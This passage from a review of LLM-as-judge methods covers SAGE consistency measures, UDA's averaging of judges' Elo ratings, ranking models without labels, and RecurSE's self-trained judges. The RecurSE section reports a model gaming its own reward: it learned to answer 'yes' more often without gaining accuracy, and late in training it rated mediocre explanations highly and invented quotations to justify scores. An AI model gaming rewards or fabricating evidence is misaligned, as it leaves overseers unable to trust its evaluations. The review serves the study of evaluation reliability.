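|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.9 | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 | 40.3% |

The paper's abstract reports nearly a quarter of difficult cases for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. This is consistent with the paper's results for Gemini, but the figure for GPT-5 Chat in those results is 43.6%.

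The second measure gives a lower limit on the error rate. If the answers have a consistent true ranking, at least 4.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts on a typical hard question are wrong, or about 14%. Most of that limit comes from pairs where the judge contradicts itself when the answers are swapped. This happens on 25% of the 15 pairs, which already requires changing about 3.75 verdicts, so checking for circular preferences adds little.

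To test whether contradictions also predict ordinary mistakes, Feng and colleagues compared the judges' results with their error rates on labelled questions. The rank correlation was about 0.8 on one benchmark and 0.9 on another. This is useful evidence, but the judges differed widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, as it did for BenchMaker. There is another reason for caution in the last column of the table. Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself most often when the answers swapped places, but its choices matched its own scores more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did.

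Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair, contradictions after swapping the order of the answers fell by 16%. But the rubric may still reward the wrong qualities.

They also tested 20 graduate students, who contradicted each other on 33% of the hard pairs, and concluded that human labels are not a reliable gold standard either. The 33% isn't directly comparable with the models' figures, because different students saw the two orders of each pair, while each model was compared only with itself. The students' figure therefore measures disagreement between people.

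A judge that always picks the longer answer would score perfectly on both SAGE measures, because its choice never depends on the order and ranking by length is always consistent. A panel of such judges would also agree on everything. Consistency is therefore a sign of accuracy only if a new judge's mistakes show up as contradictions, as they mostly did for these 13 judges.

### Moving judges towards their average

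If different judges have different biases, averaging their scores may cancel some of them out. *UDA* uses the average as a training target in place of human labels. Ten models answered 500 requests from Arena-Hard and also served as the judges. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a winner gains points and a loser drops them:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

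The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K is normally fixed at 32, so a win between two equally rated models moves each rating by 16 points. In UDA, a small neural network sets K for each comparison and can turn a win into a partial win. Its inputs include how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same request. If a judge seems to prefer answers that resemble its own, the network can reduce the effect of those verdicts.

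The network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges. The researchers then tested it on 100 new requests with human labels:

| Method | Spread between judges, in rating points | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

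The simple average agreed with people better than UDA did. UDA therefore mainly helps testers who can use only one judge, because the trained network can adjust that judge's ratings on its own. All the correlations are imprecise because they are based on only ten models.

The third row shows the danger of using agreement among judges as a goal. Without information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more with each other but much less with people, even less than when ordinary Elo ratings were used. Someone who saw only the spread between judges would have chosen this version as the best.

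Moving ratings towards an average helps only if the judges err in different directions. If a model's true rating is 1500 and two judges rate it at 1400 and 1600, their errors total 200 points, and moving both ratings to the average removes them. If the judges rate it at 1600 and 1700, their errors total 300 points. Moving both ratings to 1650 makes the judges agree but leaves the total at 300. *UDA*'s mathematical argument, which uses a simplified version of the method, supports only the claim that the total error will not grow.

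According to the UDA paper, the method can reinforce a bias that most judges share. If all ten gave the same wrong ratings, the average would be equally wrong and the network would have no differences between judges to correct.

### Ranking models without knowing their scores

Sometimes a tester only needs to know which model is better. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that when answers are marked right or wrong, an imperfect judge can rank models correctly, provided it makes errors at the same rates for every model and accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A model with a higher true score then always gets a higher raw score from the judge.

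Suppose a judge gives one model 60% and another 66%. If the judge is perfect, these are the true scores. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the true scores are 50% and 60%. Without labels, the tester can't tell which pair of scores is right, but the second model is ahead in both.

The result also holds if judges treat only their own answers differently. In that case, the tester needs at least two judges and four models, and has to leave out each judge's verdicts on its own answers.

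With three or more grades, the true order may be impossible to recover even from unlimited data. Suppose an answer gets 0 points if it is wrong, 1 if it is partly correct and 2 if it is fully correct. A judge gives these grades:

| | Wrong | Partly correct | Correct | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as judged | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Model B, as judged | 40% | 15% | 45% | 1.05 |
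| Model A, if the judge is too harsh | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Model B, if the judge is too harsh | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.10 |

If the judge makes no mistakes, B is better. If the judge instead marks a quarter of partly correct answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes, the true grades are those in the last two rows, and A is better. Both explanations produce exactly the same verdicts, and in both the judge treats the two models equally. A tester can't tell which explanation is right without knowing something about how the judge confuses the grades.

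Vossler and colleagues use a statistical model with explicit assumptions about the judge, which the tester can vary. They ranked 19 models with two inexpensive judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true one, compared with 0.72 for averaging the judges' scores. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.82 for the same version of the method and 0.83 for averaging, so the method doesn't always improve the ranking.

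Its uncertainty estimates were usually more realistic than those of the alternatives. On GPQA, its 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for intervals from resampling the questions. On a set of maths problems marked with three grades, the figure was only 56%, but it rose to 90% when the researchers allowed the judges' behaviour to vary a great deal between models.

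Unlike the other methods, this one can rank models correctly even when all the judges agree and are wrong, provided that every judge accepts the same share of each model's wrong answers. The scores are then too high, but the order is still correct. If the judges all accept a larger share of one model's wrong answers, the ranking can be wrong, and the verdicts give no sign of it. In the example in the section on correcting scores, model A appeared to beat a better model because the error rates were unequal, and the result would look the same with ten judges that gave identical verdicts.

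### A judge trained on its own evaluations

Developers can also try to improve a judge without labels. In *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to judge by grading its own judgments. It first decides whether an answer meets each of several written criteria and explains its decisions. A copy of the model then reads the explanation and scores it from 0 to 4, and this score is the only reward in training. The developers update the copy after every step, so the judge and its checker change together.

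The format of the checker's response mattered a great deal. At first, the checker answered yes or no to each criterion, like the judge. The average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but accuracy didn't improve. Training had mostly made the model more likely to answer yes, both as judge and as checker. When the checker instead gave a single score from 0 to 4, reward and accuracy rose together.

Liu and colleagues tested the judge on 100 prompts with difficult criteria whose labels people had verified. They also used other tests, which had no role in training or in deciding when to stop. These are the results for Qwen 3.5 9B:

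| Test | Before training | At step 130 | At step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria on the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| ProfBench, professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Training improved the judge on every test up to step 130. After that, its accuracy on the difficult criteria kept rising, but this was a narrow test and the judge's general ability declined. Its other results fell, in three cases to below their starting level. Late in training, the judge gave high scores to mediocre explanations and sometimes invented quotations to justify the scores.

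To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues calculate

V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

Here A is the judge's accuracy on the difficult criteria and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of the 4-point scale. The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two of its scores, and each score can be wrong. At step 130, A was 0.737 and e was about 0.26, so V was 0.74. By step 200, A had risen to 0.759, but e had risen to 0.33, lowering V to about 0.70. The drop is small for a sample of 100 prompts, but the other tests declined over the same period.

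RecurSE's reward uses no human labels, but this stopping rule does, because both A and e depend on them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though checking 100 prompts takes much less work than labelling the whole training set. The gain on the difficult criteria was smaller on two other models, at 5 points on a second small model, Gemma 4 E4B, and 4 points on the larger Qwen 3.6 27B.

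They also tried rewarding the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Accuracy on the difficult criteria rose briefly to 65.3%, then fell to 56.5%, below its starting point. A checker that never changed added only about 2 points. Having a model that improves along with the judge check the explanation evidently helped in a way that agreement alone did not.

RecurSE assumes that the model can recognise a bad explanation even when it would have written one itself. This assumption fails when the judge and the checker share a misconception. The checker then gives the judge's wrong verdict a high score, and training makes the mistake more likely. The 100 verified prompts could reveal the misconception only if at least one of them tests it.
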